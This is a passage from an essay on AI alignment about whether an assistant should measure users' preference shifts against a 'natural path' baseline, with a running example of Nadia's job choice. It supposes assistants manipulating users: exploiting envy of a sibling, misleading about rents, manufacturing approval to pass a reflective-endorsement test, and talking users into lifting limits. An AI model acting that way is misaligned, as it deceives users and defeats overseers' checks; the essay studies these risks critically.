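A defender can reply that the wish to change is often part of the natural path. A smoker who would have gone on smoking without AI may also have gone on wishing to lose the craving, in which case an assistant that helps with this serves a natural preference. This reply works only if the baseline includes what people want to want. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their 2024 model can express such wishes only indirectly, through the scores people give to the AI's actions.

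The reply also fails for changes that people can't want in advance. A teenager who finds poetry dull doesn't wish to love it, but a good teacher may change that. We accept this partly because parents and schools can see what the teacher is doing and object. An assistant in private conversation with a teenager isn't supervised this way unless someone arranges it.

### Serving someone who doesn't exist

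In December Nadia asks for the city job. If the assistant follows her natural path, it gets her the local job, which she would prefer if her weight were 0.45. But that isn't her actual weight, so she will work at a job she scores at 0.49 when she could have had one she scores at 0.65.

We sometimes act for a different version of the person in front of us. A host who takes a drunk guest's car keys, for example, is acting for the sober guest, who will be there tomorrow and will probably be grateful. Acting for the Nadia who never had an assistant is different, because that Nadia will never exist.

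A better reply is to apply the baseline only to future influence. Farquhar and colleagues' method does this by starting from Nadia's present preferences. The imaginary Nadia then stays close to the real one, at least over short plans, but the method doesn't undo any earlier manipulation. Designers therefore have to choose between serving an imaginary person and accepting the assistant's past influence on the real one.

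### Judging how the change happened

One alternative is to judge how a person's values changed instead of where they ended up. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A plausible test is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. By this test, a shift of 0.30 may be legitimate if Nadia asked for salary figures, argued about them and took a month to think, while even a shift of 0.05 may not be if the assistant mentioned her brother's salary whenever she hesitated.

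A practical advantage of this standard is that the evidence comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes criteria for separating distorted values from genuine development. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a moral position and resenting having left moral judgement to the AI. Signs of development include pushing back, feeling clearer about the new view and describing it as one's own decision. Under these criteria, the user must also connect the change or regret to the AI.

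Criteria like these detect influence that people have noticed. A person completely manipulated by an assistant may still feel clear and believe that the decision was their own. A baseline can help because, if the assistant's users change their preferences and similar people without it don't, that is evidence of influence even if no user reports any.

### Asking people how they wish to change

We could also let people decide which influences they accept. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence users. Many wanted it to leave decisions to them, and others worried about bias. The figure comes from sorting respondents' statements into categories, so the other 82% didn't necessarily welcome influence. Respondents also put conditions on some of their other demands, such as no aggressive language unless the user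 explicitly asks for it.

It matters when we ask people to judge what happened. Kanwal and Tran propose a test of *reflective endorsement*, which measures how dissatisfied people are with the whole course of events when they look back at the end of the period. But an AI can pass this test by producing the approval itself, as Alice's assistant did when it eased her worries about unhealthy food until she was content.

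Asking beforehand avoids this, but people then have to judge changes they haven't experienced. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform both what people know and who they are. They also cite Richard Pettigrew's proposal to give weight to a person's past, present and expected future selves. An assistant could influence the result of this weighing too, because it affects which future selves the person should expect.

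A person's considered view of their own desires can also be the product of oppression. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to want to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If we defer to her view of how she should change, we help her suppress the part of her that objects.

Advance wishes are probably most reliable when they concern methods. In January, Nadia can't know how much she should care in December about income, but she can decide that she doesn't want her assistant to use her envy of her brother to influence her.

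### What a better-informed person would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It should act only where these *extrapolated* wishes agree.

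The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but we can apply it to one person. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary that Yudkowsky edited with others, describes the proposal explicitly as a counterfactual about what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control.

Nadia's idealised preferences are therefore as counterfactual as her natural path. On the natural path, she has no AI but keeps her ignorance, habits and relatives. Her idealised preferences are those she would have if she were well informed and had more self-control, with or without an AI. They are a better guide on the gambling and the ten rejections, since she would probably stop betting and would know that she could get the city job.

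But the ideal is much harder to estimate than the natural path. People who wait a year for an assistant give us a rough idea of the natural path, but no control group contains people who know everything. Whoever defines the ideal must also decide what counts as an improvement. One designer might think better self-control means that Nadia works harder, and another that she stops checking her email at night. Carroll and colleagues point out that picking one outlook as correct requires a moral judgement. They also exclude from their analysis any outlook the person could not reach, which may rule out the ideal one.

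Yudkowsky recognised that extrapolation can go too far. The *distance* of an extrapolated wish is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now, and its *spread* is how unpredictable it is. He thought we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, but that AI needed different precautions. He also wanted distance and spread to weaken positive instructions much faster than warnings, so that we would listen if a distant future self told us to stop, but demand far more certainty before doing something specific on that self's behalf.

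We can apply the same measures to the natural path. Its distance is usually short, since Nadia at 0.70 can easily understand someone at 0.45. Its spread may be wide, because small events could have changed where she ended up.

### Warning sign, limit or target

How much authority the natural path needs depends on its use, and as a warning sign it needs almost none. The baseline has to be reasonably accurate, but nobody has to regard it as good. A bank that queries an unusual payment isn't claiming that the customer's usual payments are wise. Similarly, if an assistant's users end the year 0.25 above their baseline on average, someone should examine how the assistant talks to them and ask what they think of the change. They may find nothing wrong. A shift of zero doesn't rule out a problem with the assistant, as the case of Marta showed.

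A limit needs more authority because it will block some good changes. The justification is that a company shouldn't be able to move people far without their agreement, even in a direction it thinks is good. This gives the natural path authority over the assistant, but not over Nadia, who can still change her mind after talking to Marta. Kanwal and Tran consider a no-intervention baseline appropriate for limiting manipulation. They also think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a daily companion should face stricter requirements than a tool someone uses once a year.

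People should be able to relax the limit for a purpose they choose, such as giving up gambling. They should do so in advance and outside the conversation, because an assistant that can change someone's preferences can probably also talk them into relaxing the limit.

Using the natural path as a target would mean overriding what Nadia says she wants, so the path would have to be a better guide to her good than she is. That could be true if we had separate evidence of manipulation and a precise estimate of the path. Suppose that in October the assistant misled her about rents, and she must choose a job by Friday. Her natural 0.45 may then be a better guide than her current 0.70. Even so, it would be better to correct the false figures and let her choose again. If deprivation shaped the path, or if she changed her mind through open discussion, her present view should have more authority.

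Training complicates this because a single score can serve two purposes. A baseline that doesn't depend on what the assistant does can remove its incentive to manipulate people, even if the estimate is wrong. But the assistant also learns from that score which job to find, and for that the baseline has to be accurate for Nadia.
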